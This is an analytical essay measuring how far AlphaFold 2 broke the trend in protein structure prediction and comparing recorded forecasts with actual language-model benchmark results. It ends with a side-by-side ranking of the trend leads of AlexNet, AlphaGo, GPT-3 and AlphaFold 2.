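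### The trend lead

The free modelling targets are the best place to look for a break in the trend, because predictions for easy targets had been fairly good for years. AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) gives the best score on the hardest targets as around 40 in 2016, under 60 in 2018 and 87.0 in 2020. Bouatta and colleagues confirm these figures and give the exact 2018 median, 58.9. The only figure for 1994 is a rough one from Andrei Lupas, one of the 2020 assessors, who said that scores for large, difficult proteins were then about 20, no better than random.

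From 1994 to 2018 the best score rose by 38.9 points, or 1.62 a year. AlphaFold 2 then gained 28.1 points in two years. At the old rate this would have taken 28.1 / 1.62 = 17.3 years, which gives AlphaFold 2 a lead of about 15 years over the trend. But from 2016 to 2018 the score rose by 18.9 points, or 9.45 a year. At that rate the gain would have taken 3.0 years, and the lead is only one year. Both leads are original calculations using AI Impacts' method, not figures published by CASP or DeepMind.

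The two answers differ because progress was uneven. AlQuraishi describes roughly ten years of almost no improvement before the 2012 contest. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report a similar pattern for a related task, predicting which amino acids touch each other. Accuracy stayed at around 20% from 2000 to 2014, then rose to just under 50% in 2016 and about 70% in 2018. The first gain came from better statistics for detecting coevolution, in which positions in a protein change together, and the second came from deep learning. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, couteiral, a researcher who joined the field in 2017, writes that a breakthrough that felt sudden owed much to a decade of slow work on coevolution.

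The 15-year figure therefore averages a long standstill with a few years of rapid improvement. The faster pace meets AI Impacts' test of two fast steps in a row, because AlQuraishi judged the gain from 2014 to 2016 to be about as large as the one in 2018. The recent rate is the better basis for judging AlphaFold 2. The old, slow trend had already broken by 2018, when the first AlphaFold came about 19 years earlier than the average rate from 1994 to 2016 implied.

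A single two-year step is still a weak basis for a trend, and other estimates of the recent pace put AlphaFold 2 somewhat further ahead. AlQuraishi estimated that the 2018 gain was about 1.8 times the average gain per contest from 2012 to 2016. This suggests that scores had earlier been rising by about 5 points a year, which puts AlphaFold 2 about three years ahead of the trend, though he used average scores instead of medians.

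DeepMind's closest rival in 2018 scored 52.5 on the hardest targets, and its closest rival in 2020 scored about 62. At that pace, the rivals would have needed another five years or so to reach 87.

As with AlexNet's error rate, the scale also matters. One can treat 100 minus the GDT_TS as an error, which fell from 80 in 1994 to 60, 41.1 and then 13, and use its logarithm or reciprocal:

| Earlier trend | Lead on raw score | Lead on logarithm of error | Lead on reciprocal of error |
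|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 to 2018 | 15.3 years | 39.5 years | 104.7 years |
| 2016 to 2018 | 1.0 years | 4.1 years | 11.7 years |

The reciprocal column is the least reliable because it is very sensitive to small differences near the top of the scale. If the best attainable score is 95 instead of 100, the 11.7 years becomes 18.4. On the raw score and the logarithm, AlphaFold 2 was one to four years ahead of the recent trend, which is not a substantial discontinuity. It was well over ten years ahead of the long-run trend on every scale. It is hard to call the discontinuity robust when its size depends so much on the choice of scale and trend.

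CASP uses new proteins each time, and *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13* warns that this makes progress hard to measure. The organisers may also score larger and more complicated pieces of protein as programs improve. They found the 2020 targets harder than those of the previous few contests, though AlQuraishi had wondered whether the targets were unusually easy. If anything, the raw scores therefore understate the improvement.

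### Computing, data and staff

It is hard to calculate a trend that adjusts for data and computing, but extra data or computing alone probably cannot explain the jump. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on public structures and sequences that its rivals could also use. Training took a few weeks on the equivalent of roughly 100 to 200 GPUs. DeepMind called this amount of computing relatively modest compared with other leading AI models. AlQuraishi thought it was a lot by academic standards but unsurprising for such a problem. He was more puzzled by the computing needed for each prediction, which Hassabis had put at 5 to 40 GPUs for hours to days.

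DeepMind also had a larger team than a typical academic group, and it had worked on AlphaFold for four years. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the other entrants together probably had far more people and computing power, but split among many competing groups. They suggest that research funders, especially in the United States, should reconsider their preference for small projects. Their explanation is plausible, though a larger academic project might not have found the same design.

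### What people expected

AlQuraishi's forecasts are unusually informative because he wrote one of them down two years before the result. In December 2018 he extended the trend and wrote that "perhaps in two CASPs", meaning by 2022, the average GDT_TS might reach about 85, the level at which he thought the problem of finding a protein's overall shape could be called solved. He added that there was "no real reason to believe" the trend would continue without new ideas. He also warned that DeepMind's engineering skill might not produce another such gain, because its entry into the field was a one-time event.

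In December 2020 AlQuraishi summarised this forecast as a median score between 70 and 90 by 2022. He said he had also expected, without writing it down, that most targets would not score above 90 until the late 2020s. Before the 2020 results were public, he heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved and guessed that its median was about 80. When he learned it was 92.4, he was astonished, and wrote that he had never expected to see such a rapid scientific advance.

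So AlphaFold 2 reached the level in his written forecast two years early, and the level in his unwritten one perhaps seven to nine years early. He may have misremembered the unwritten forecast, but he had little reason to exaggerate his mistake, since some people on Twitter were crediting his 2018 post as a correct prediction. He disagreed with them, pointing out that he had expected a typical error of 4 ångströms by 2022 and that AlphaFold 2 had achieved 1.6 in 2020. The next best group was about where he had expected the whole field to be.

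In 2008 the contest's organisers added a category for refining predictions, because they assumed that reaching atomic accuracy would require detailed simulation of physical forces. Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that the 2020 results suggest this assumption was wrong. AlQuraishi had shared the assumption to some extent, since he might once have said that such accuracy was impossible without physical simulation.

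Other reactions are harder to date or quantify. Moult said that after many "stops and starts" he had wondered whether the field would ever solve the problem. The structural biologist Venki Ramakrishnan said the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". DeepMind printed both statements in its announcement and presumably chose them for their enthusiasm. Ramakrishnan did not name the people he meant, and AlQuraishi had expected the advance to take years rather than decades.

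The organisers were surprised enough to wonder whether DeepMind had cheated. Lupas set the program an extra challenge, a protein from a microbe's cell membrane. Nobody could have leaked its structure, because it was still unknown after his department had spent a decade trying to solve it. He told Chemistry World (2020) that with DeepMind's model they solved it "in half an hour".

Earlier in 2020 there had been one warning of AlphaFold 2's success, but almost nobody could have recognised it at the time. The CASP community had jointly predicted the shapes of ten proteins from the coronavirus that causes Covid-19, and DeepMind had contributed models from an earlier version of AlphaFold 2. When experimenters later solved two of the structures, DeepMind's models proved by far the most accurate. But of the many methods researchers had used to pick the best models, only one had selected a DeepMind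 model, and for only one protein. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think some methods failed because they relied on agreement between models, and DeepMind's were unlike the rest.

DeepMind itself probably had a good idea of how well it was doing while the contest was still running. Its network estimated its own errors, and these estimates turned out to be accurate, with an average score of 0.91 out of 1.

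### Was the problem solved?

On 30 November 2020 CASP announced that "an artificial intelligence (AI) solution to the challenge has been found". In a later paper, the organisers were more specific, calling the problem solved "at least for single, ordered, proteins" (ordered proteins settle into a stable shape). Some of the assessors were also cautious about the word "solve". Kinch, Kryshtafovych and colleagues (2020) put it in quotation marks on a conference slide in *3D assessment*, where they wrote that it had taken 26 years to "solve" the folding problem.

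Part of the dispute arose because people use "protein folding" for several problems. AlQuraishi distinguished five: predicting the shape of a single domain, the shape of a whole protein chain, the shape of a complex of several chains, the different shapes one protein can take, and the process by which a chain folds. He thought AlphaFold 2 could reliably predict the shape of a whole chain if it had the sequences of related proteins.

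He still considered "solution" a fair word, because he believed the central scientific question had an answer. Complexes and unusual proteins might take a great deal of work, but he now saw them as engineering problems because experts knew roughly what to do. He saw the folding process differently, and could not say whether understanding it would take 5 years or 100.

The crystallographer John Helliwell objected within days that a fold is not a structure. A fold is the path of the chain through space, while a structure includes the position of every atom. Helliwell points out in *DeepMind and CASP14* that a protein's function depends on such details. About a third of proteins contain metals, and AlphaFold 2 did not predict which metal would bind or where. Drug designers also need to know how a protein binds to small molecules.

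GDT_TS measures the position of only one carbon atom per amino acid, so it cannot settle this objection. But Bouatta and colleagues also report errors that include the side chains, the atoms that branch off the main chain, and in half the cases the typical error was below 2.1 ångströms. AlphaFold 2 also placed the surrounding atoms accurately in two targets that contained zinc and one that contained two haem groups, the iron-bearing molecules found in blood, although its calculations included neither zinc nor haem. So it predicted much more than the path of the chain, but a biologist would still have had to identify what was bound there.

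Proteins that take several shapes caused a different difficulty, because a program that gives one answer per sequence cannot be right about all of them. One target, a transporter that moves substances across a membrane, can open towards either side. DeepMind's first five predictions were almost identical, so the team changed the program's inputs to make it produce the alternative shape. The third of its submitted models matched the experiment best. The teams had not known that the measured protein had a large molecule in its pore, which held it in the less expected position.

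AlphaFold 2's worst failure shows its difficulty with protein complexes. The target was a protein from a bacterium's tail-like flagellum, where dozens of copies hold each other in place. The best of DeepMind's five predictions scored only 50, partly because a single copy has different surroundings from a copy in the complex.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues also discuss the objection that a real protein folds without any information about its evolutionary relatives, while AlphaFold 2 uses their sequences. They reply that in the 2020 contest AlphaFold 2's accuracy on the hardest targets did not fall when there were few related sequences. In DeepMind's larger tests, accuracy did fall when there were fewer than about 30 related sequences, although some predictions from a single sequence were still very good.

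The second objection is that predicting a protein's final shape does not explain how the chain gets there. Levinthal had argued that a protein must follow a specific path, because it could never find its shape by random search. The organisers answer that energy falls gradually as a protein folds, so the protein needs no special path, and that researchers have designed many proteins without planning a path for them. This answer supports predicting shapes without modelling the folding process, but it does not explain that process. Bouatta and colleagues compare a good prediction program to a new experimental technique that reveals shapes without explaining the physics.

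Proteopedia's *Theoretical models* reports that the success rate for predicting the overall shape and contact points of complexes rose from 31% in 2020 to 90% at the next contest, in 2022. It credits this largely to other teams' use of AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold that DeepMind had trained on complexes. This is good evidence for AlQuraishi's view that predicting complexes had become an engineering problem.

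Some single chains were also still hard to predict in the 2022 round. AlphaFold 2 made the best prediction for one large protein with several domains, but that prediction had a GDT_TS of only 24. The organisers added categories for RNA and for proteins bound to small molecules, neither of which AlphaFold 2 had been built to predict.

### Publication, copying and use

MIT Technology Review published *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020) on the day of the announcement. Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* quoted Moult as saying, "This is a big deal."

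Other researchers could not copy the method so quickly, because DeepMind at first revealed little about it. AlQuraishi complained that its 2020 conference presentation "barely resembled a methods talk". The organisers agreed that it fell short of the standard they expected, and Lupas told Chemistry World that the team had not been "too clear about what they're doing". In 2018, by contrast, DeepMind had given enough detail for many groups to start reproducing its results right away.

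The delay was fairly short. In July 2021, Baker's group published RoseTTAFold, a program based partly on ideas DeepMind had outlined. Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe its reported accuracy as similar to AlphaFold 2's. DeepMind published its full method and code on 15 July, seven and a half months after the contest. After the 2018 contest, rivals had needed up to two years to overtake the first AlphaFold, even though DeepMind had been more open about it.

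By the 2022 contest most of the field had adopted AlphaFold. DeepMind did not enter, but Nature's *After AlphaFold* reports that the most successful entries incorporated AlphaFold. "Everyone is using AlphaFold," said Yang Zhang, whose group had come second in 2018.

AlphaFold 2 helped experimental biologists even before DeepMind released the code. X-ray measurements of a crystal do not give the positions of the atoms directly, and a good predicted shape can help researchers interpret them. Models from the 2020 contest helped researchers solve three difficult crystal structures. In July 2021, DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory launched a public database where biologists could look up AlphaFold 2's predictions without running the program. A year later, DeepMind expanded the database to nearly all catalogued proteins.

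In 2020 AlQuraishi thought that AlphaFold 2 would probably not change drug discovery in the short term, because most of the cost comes after researchers know the structure of the target. But basic researchers adopted it very widely, and DeepMind's 2021 paper had nearly 43,000 citations by November 2025. Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction. Baker received the other half for designing new proteins by computer.

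## Language-model benchmarks with forecasts on record

AlQuraishi's 2018 forecast shows what one well-informed person expected of protein structure prediction. Since 2021, several organisations have collected forecasts of language-model scores from groups of people, who answered fixed questions before anyone knew the results. Most of the questions are about benchmarks, which are sets of problems with agreed answers. Unlike famous results, which people often remember because they were surprising, these forecasts can show how often people are surprised and in which direction.

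### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches machine learning at Berkeley, opened a forecasting contest on four benchmarks, two of which tested language models. MATH has problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and a program has to produce the answer itself. MMLU is the multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects on which Gopher later scored 60%. The other two benchmarks used videos (Something Something v2) and pictures altered to mislead programs (adversarial CIFAR-10).

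For the contest described in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, Steinhardt (2022) recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 people competed for $5,000 per benchmark. They assigned probabilities to a range of possible scores on each benchmark for the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, which reviews the contest, calls the participants superforecasters, though at least one prominent participant said he did not officially hold that title.

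| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 68% |

The forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would score above 20% on MATH by then. They had expected 52% in 2025, so the actual score came about three years early. Their forecasts for the other two benchmarks were closer. Programs improved somewhat faster than forecast on videos and somewhat more slowly on altered pictures.

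### Bad luck or bad forecasting?

The size of the error in the MATH forecast depended partly on timing. The winning score came from Minerva, a model trained on a large amount of mathematical text, and its developers published the result within a day of the deadline. Until then the best published score was about 7%, although the Minerva paper mentions an unpublished one of about 20%. If the paper had appeared a few days later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecast for 2025 was also far too low, and a delay of a few days would not have changed that.

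The forecasting website may have contributed to the errors too, because it limited how wide a range people could give. Eli Lifland, a participant, thought there was a 40% chance that this limit was why the MMLU result fell outside his 90% range. He thought the MATH result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile anyway. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a separate group with a good record, to forecast MATH scores using software without such a limit. They gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026, though Minerva reached 50.3% in 2022.

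The forecasters had some reason for caution. The MATH paper had reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms. But it covered few models, so this trend was weak evidence. One reader of Steinhardt's review suggested looking instead at how quickly scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, the last-word test, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

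MATH may also have been easier than it seemed. The university students who tried it scored between 40% and 90%, but they had one hour for 20 problems and had to calculate by hand. Another reader looked through the problems and thought many, perhaps most, were routine.

### Smaller misses on perplexity

Forecasters came much closer on perplexity, where lower is better. In Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art language modelling performance on One Billion Word* (2021), 41 people forecast a record of 21.4 for January 2022, and the actual record was 20.25. In Metaculus' question on WikiText-103 (2021), 26 people forecast a record of 15.5 for February 2023, and the actual record was 14.8. Both records were about 5% better than forecast.

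These misses were small partly because the records hardly moved. The WikiText-103 question excluded models trained on extra text, which ruled out most of the largest models. Its record was still 15.79 in June 2021, so the forecasters were expecting an improvement of about 0.3, while the actual improvement was about 1.0. They were also too confident, since Metaculus's weighted forecast gave only about an 8% chance to a One Billion Word record of 20.25 or lower.

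Both questions belonged to a tournament that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. He found no overall tendency for forecasts to be too high or too low, but forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of new research papers.

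The tournament also indicates how often large surprises happen. On 8 of its 32 benchmark questions, progress was faster than the forecasters' 90th percentile. If their probabilities had been accurate, this would have happened about three times. Most of the questions were about images, and only one of the eight, One Billion Word, was about language. On the eleven language questions, models did clearly better than the median forecast five times, about as well three times and worse three times. Some of these questions covered the same benchmark on different dates, so the eleven results are not independent.

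### Better forecasts for 2023 and 2025

In July 2022, soon after Minerva's result, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. His *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) compares them with the results. Accuracy reached 69.6% on MATH, slightly below his median forecast, and 86.4% on MMLU, somewhat above his median for that benchmark. Metaculus users did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters were reasonably accurate on MATH, but their summer 2022 median for MMLU, 72.5%, was again far too low.

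Steinhardt had also written down his reasoning, which is useful to check because two accurate forecasts could easily have been luck. He correctly expected larger models to bring most of the gain on MMLU. For MATH, he named most of the sources of improvement but forgot that developers would also train the larger models on more data.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which 421 people forecast five benchmarks for the end of 2025. The benchmarks tested a wide range of skills:

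- RE-Bench: machine-learning research, where a score of 1 matches a human expert
- SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software
- Cybench: tasks from hacking competitions
- OSWorld: simple jobs on a computer
- FrontierMath: very hard mathematics

The table below compares the five forecasts with three earlier ones. The last column gives the actual improvement divided by the improvement forecasters expected. A value of 1 means the forecast was exactly right, and a higher value means progress was faster than forecast.

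| Benchmark and date | Earlier score | Forecast | Result | Real gain divided by expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 7.5 |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 44% | 57.1% | 68% | 1.8 |
| WikiText-103 perplexity, February 2023 | 15.79 | 15.5 | 14.8 | 3.4 |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
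| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |

By this measure, the forecast for WikiText-103 was worse than the one for MMLU, even though it missed by less than one point of perplexity. The forecasts for 2025 were much better than those of 2021. Some respondents had extra help, because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the records to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. Measured from those scores, the ratio is still about 1.0 for FrontierMath but falls to 0.6 for SWE-bench Verified.

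The respondents were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. Most had heard of the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, which ran it. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. This half forecast the benchmarks no better than the rest, so optimism about the technology probably doesn't explain the respondents' accuracy.

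The miss was largest on Cybench. Part of the error was about what companies would publish, since many respondents expected them to avoid reporting high scores, which would suggest a dangerous ability to attack computers.

### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. One question was about *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a set of programming problems from international competitions. When the benchmark came out, the best model solved none of the hard problems without outside tools.

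In November and December 2025, the median expert on the panel forecast a score of 14% on the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has since scored 33% on problems from the third quarter of 2025. That score matches the 2030 forecast almost five years early and guarantees that the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or more.

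The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. The set had only 15, so the 33% score means five solved, and the 14% forecast means about two. A reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved only one problem each, but three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added just two to the total. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025. The two scores conflict, possibly because they refer to different problem sets, but both are well above the forecast.

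Another question concerned the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured by the hours a skilled human would need. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

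On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In less than three weeks, the record had risen by about 84% of the increase that experts expected by December. Todd dates this level to April, so the model may already have reached it when some panelists answered. If so, those panelists were in the same position as the Metaculus users who forecast AlphaGo's success without knowing that it had beaten Fan Hui.

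Todd, who belongs to the panel, also reports his own mistakes. In August 2025 he forecast that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026. It was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026, close to the 97% he had expected for 2030. The respondents to the AI Digest survey had older information than he did, but they forecast the 2025 score almost exactly.

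He explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and many of his forecasts fell halfway between the new pace and the old one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, when on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Forecasts about unsolved mathematics may prove much less accurate. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, by 2040. Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. An AI system appears to have solved one in September 2026, but mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof, and doing so could take years.

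Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games without instructions, had one of the fastest rises of 2026. The best score at its release in March was 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, later revised this to 0.50%. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7% on its standard test setup.

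The scoring formula makes such a rise steeper. The score for each completed level is the ratio of a good human player's action count to the AI's, squared and capped at 100%. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes 1.3 times as many scores 59%.

It is hard to say how much the rise surprised people without a forecast that has a number and a date. The researcher François Chollet came closest to giving one after the release. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that he said any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards artificial general intelligence. This describes how he would interpret a jump, not how likely he thought it was.

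### Experts and general forecasters

The best comparison of experts with superforecasters comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
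| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts had given each result at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. But the four results are closely related, so anyone who expected fast progress in language models would have done better on all of them. Across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered topics like weapons and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

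Some of the experts' advantage on MATH may have come from learning in time of Minerva's result, which appeared just before most people submitted their first forecasts. In their first forecasts, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, barely above the score Minerva had already reached. They raised their forecasts in the second stage.

Experts' forecasts also depend on how they are asked. In 2022 Steinhardt thought that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse than his contestants. He had found the 52% forecast for 2025 surprisingly high, and someone had called MATH pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. A year later he noted that these impressions came from informal conversations. Experts did better when they gave numbers and had money at stake, perhaps partly because the more knowledgeable ones chose to take part.

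A mid-2022 AI Impacts survey is evidence that experts underestimated progress in language models. Planned Obsolescence reports that the researchers surveyed expected it to be years before models could write a high-school history essay or answer factual questions better than an expert. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months of the survey.

Superforecasters sometimes expect faster progress than experts do. In the 2026 survey on METR's time horizon, the superforecasters' median date for a horizon of eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

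None of these comparisons separates the people who build the models from other experts. One reader who had entered both the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament skipped the MMLU questions because they had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. People in that position could have forecast the score almost perfectly, but they had to keep it secret.

### Why the forecasts were usually too low

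Large forecasting errors on benchmarks have mostly been underestimates, but the format of the questions makes this more likely. The best score on a benchmark cannot fall. When the MATH record was 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could be at most 5.8 points too high but up to 87.3 points too low. Researchers also tend to design new benchmarks so that current models fail them, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. The average size of the errors therefore exaggerates how pessimistic forecasters were. A fairer measure is how often the result exceeded their median forecast, which happened on about two-thirds of the Metaculus benchmark questions.

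Forecasts on other subjects have erred in both directions. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers expected programs to write simple sorting algorithms around 2026, but this happened in 2021. They also expected faster progress in games and robotics than followed. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found that on one group of earlier questions, forecasters were overconfident and erred in both directions. In the 2022 tournament, the same people who underestimated AI overestimated how quickly hydrogen from renewable electricity would become cheap, so they were not cautious about every technology.

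Revenue is harder to predict than benchmark scores. The AI Digest respondents expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. But they overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

Todd judges that heads of AI companies, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

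Even some forecasters known for expecting rapid AI progress have recently moved their forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that an estimate by METR had surprised them. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, largely because of help from AI. The estimate was uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The most optimistic of the forecasters had previously given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace all of a company's human researchers before 2029. All of them now thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

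## The four cases side by side

The table collects the main figures for the four systems. The last two columns count from the day each result became public.

| System | Trend lead | Earlier record | Extra inputs | Best evidence of what insiders expected | Time until rivals matched it | Time until a broad outside response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2.5 to 7 years | One earlier step, from 2010 to 2011 | Two graphics cards | None of the five rival teams used a neural network | About a year | None at the time, though Google bought the team's company after five months |
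| AlphaGo (the version that beat Fan Hui) | 4 to 16 years | Ranks since 2009, with a slowdown after 2012 | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs and a team of 15 to 20 | Coulom's guess in 2014 of maybe ten years | 10 to 14 months to reach professional strength | One day |
| GPT-3 | 0.5 to 1.1 years in model size | Less than three years of model sizes | Ten times the parameters of any comparable model, and about $5 million for training | OpenAI's scaling law of January 2020 | At most 21 months | Two and a half years |
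| AlphaFold 2 | 1 to 12 years on the trend since 2016, 15 to 105 on the trend since 1994 | Contests since 1994, with very uneven progress | 100 to 200 GPUs for a few weeks and a larger team than most | AlQuraishi's forecast in 2018 of an average score of about 85 by 2022 | Seven and a half months | The same day |

### Ranking the trend leads

A fair ranking has to treat all four records in the same way. Much of the spread in the trend leads comes from choosing between the pace just before the result and the average pace over the whole record. Using the recent pace gives AlphaGo a longer lead, because Go programs had slowed down before it, and AlphaFold 2 a shorter one, because protein structure prediction had sped up. Choosing the pace separately for each case could put either system far ahead of the other.

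The next table applies the same rule to every system and gives each lead in years. For AlphaGo, the whole-record pace is 0.83 dan a year, based on the five dan that Zen gained between 2009 and 2015. Taking the logarithm of the error changes only the figures for AlexNet and AlphaFold 2, because the other two records are not error rates.

| Rule | AlexNet | AlphaGo | GPT-3 | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
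| Recent pace, raw score | 2.9 | 15.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Recent pace, logarithm of error | 4.1 | 15.8 | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| Whole record, raw score | 2.9 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 15.3 |
| Whole record, logarithm of error | 4.1 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 39.5 |

GPT-3 ranks last in every row, though it trails AlphaFold 2 by only about four months in the first row. The comparison is uneven because GPT-3's lead is measured in parameters, which are an input, while the other three systems' leads are measured in performance. GPT-3 might rank higher if someone had kept yearly scores for learning from examples.

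AlphaGo is ahead of AlexNet in every row, partly because of its hardware. With two graphics cards, the same number AlexNet used for training, AlphaGo was 3.5 dan above Crazy Stone. That is a lead of 4.2 years at the whole-record pace, about the same as AlexNet's.

AlphaFold 2 can rank first, third or level with AlexNet, so its rank reflects the choice of trend more than the program itself. On these scales, no system passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold at both paces. AlphaFold 2 would pass it at both if progress were measured by the reciprocal of the error, but that scale is the least reliable for a score so close to its maximum.

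### AlQuraishi's comparison with ImageNet

In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi objected to people calling AlphaFold 2's result the "ImageNet moment" of protein science. To him, the phrase meant the first time deep learning beat older methods and made a field take notice, and the closest equivalent for proteins was a 2016 paper by Jinbo Xu. He called the 2012 ImageNet advance "incremental" compared with AlphaFold 2, which he likened to reaching 2020's ImageNet accuracies in 2012.

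He gave no figures for ImageNet, but one can test the comparison against the best top-5 error of each year:

| Year | Best top-5 error | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 25.8% | Contest |
| 2012 | 16.4% | Contest |
| 2013 | 11.7% | Contest |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Contest |
| 2015 | 3.6% | Contest |
| 2016 | 3.0% | Contest |
| 2017 | 2.3% | Contest |
| 2018 | 2.4% | Validation images, single network |
| 2019 | 2.0% | Validation images, single network |
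| 2020 | 1.3% | Validation images, single network |

According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the 2015 winner, ResNet, was the first to beat a trained person, and the organisers retired this part of the contest after 2017. ImageNet lists the 2016 winner's error as 2.991%. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017), by the 2017 winners, reports their error as 2.251%.

The later figures come from research papers and are not fully comparable with the contest scores. Contest winners averaged several networks, while the papers usually tested one. The best single network from the 2017 winners had an error of 3.58%, so the higher error in 2018 does not mean that image recognition got worse. The record networks from 2018 onwards also learned from hundreds of millions of extra pictures. The 2019 figure may be slightly too high, because one of the networks that later reached 1.3% was first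 described in November 2019.

The 2020 figure comes from Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2020), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*. Their best network without extra images had an error of 2.4%. They also warned that researchers were adjusting their networks on the same validation images they used for the final test, which can make a network look better than it is. On a newer set of images, chosen to resemble the originals, their record network had an error of 3.9%. Pham, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Meta Pseudo Labels*, reduced the validation error to 1.2%, but that result is from a version dated March 2021.

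Taken literally, AlQuraishi's comparison means that the error fell by 95% in a single contest, from 25.8% to 1.3%. If we treat 100 minus the GDT_TS as an error, AlphaFold 2 cut the error on the hardest targets by 68% in one contest, from 41.1 to 13.0. A 95% cut would have required a score of about 98, which is beyond experimental accuracy, so the contest could hardly have recorded it.

One can also turn the question round and ask what error AlexNet would have needed for a jump as large as AlphaFold 2's. The answer depends on how one measures the jump:

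| Measure of AlphaFold 2's jump | Size of the jump | Equal ImageNet error in 2012 | First contest to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in error since the previous contest | 68% | 8.2% | 2014 |
| Typical error compared with the next best group's (1.6 against about 4 ångströms) | 60% lower | 10.5% | 2014 |
| Share of the gap to expert accuracy that it closed | 78% | 9.7% | 2014 |
| Reaching expert accuracy | About as accurate as an experiment | 5.1% | 2015 |

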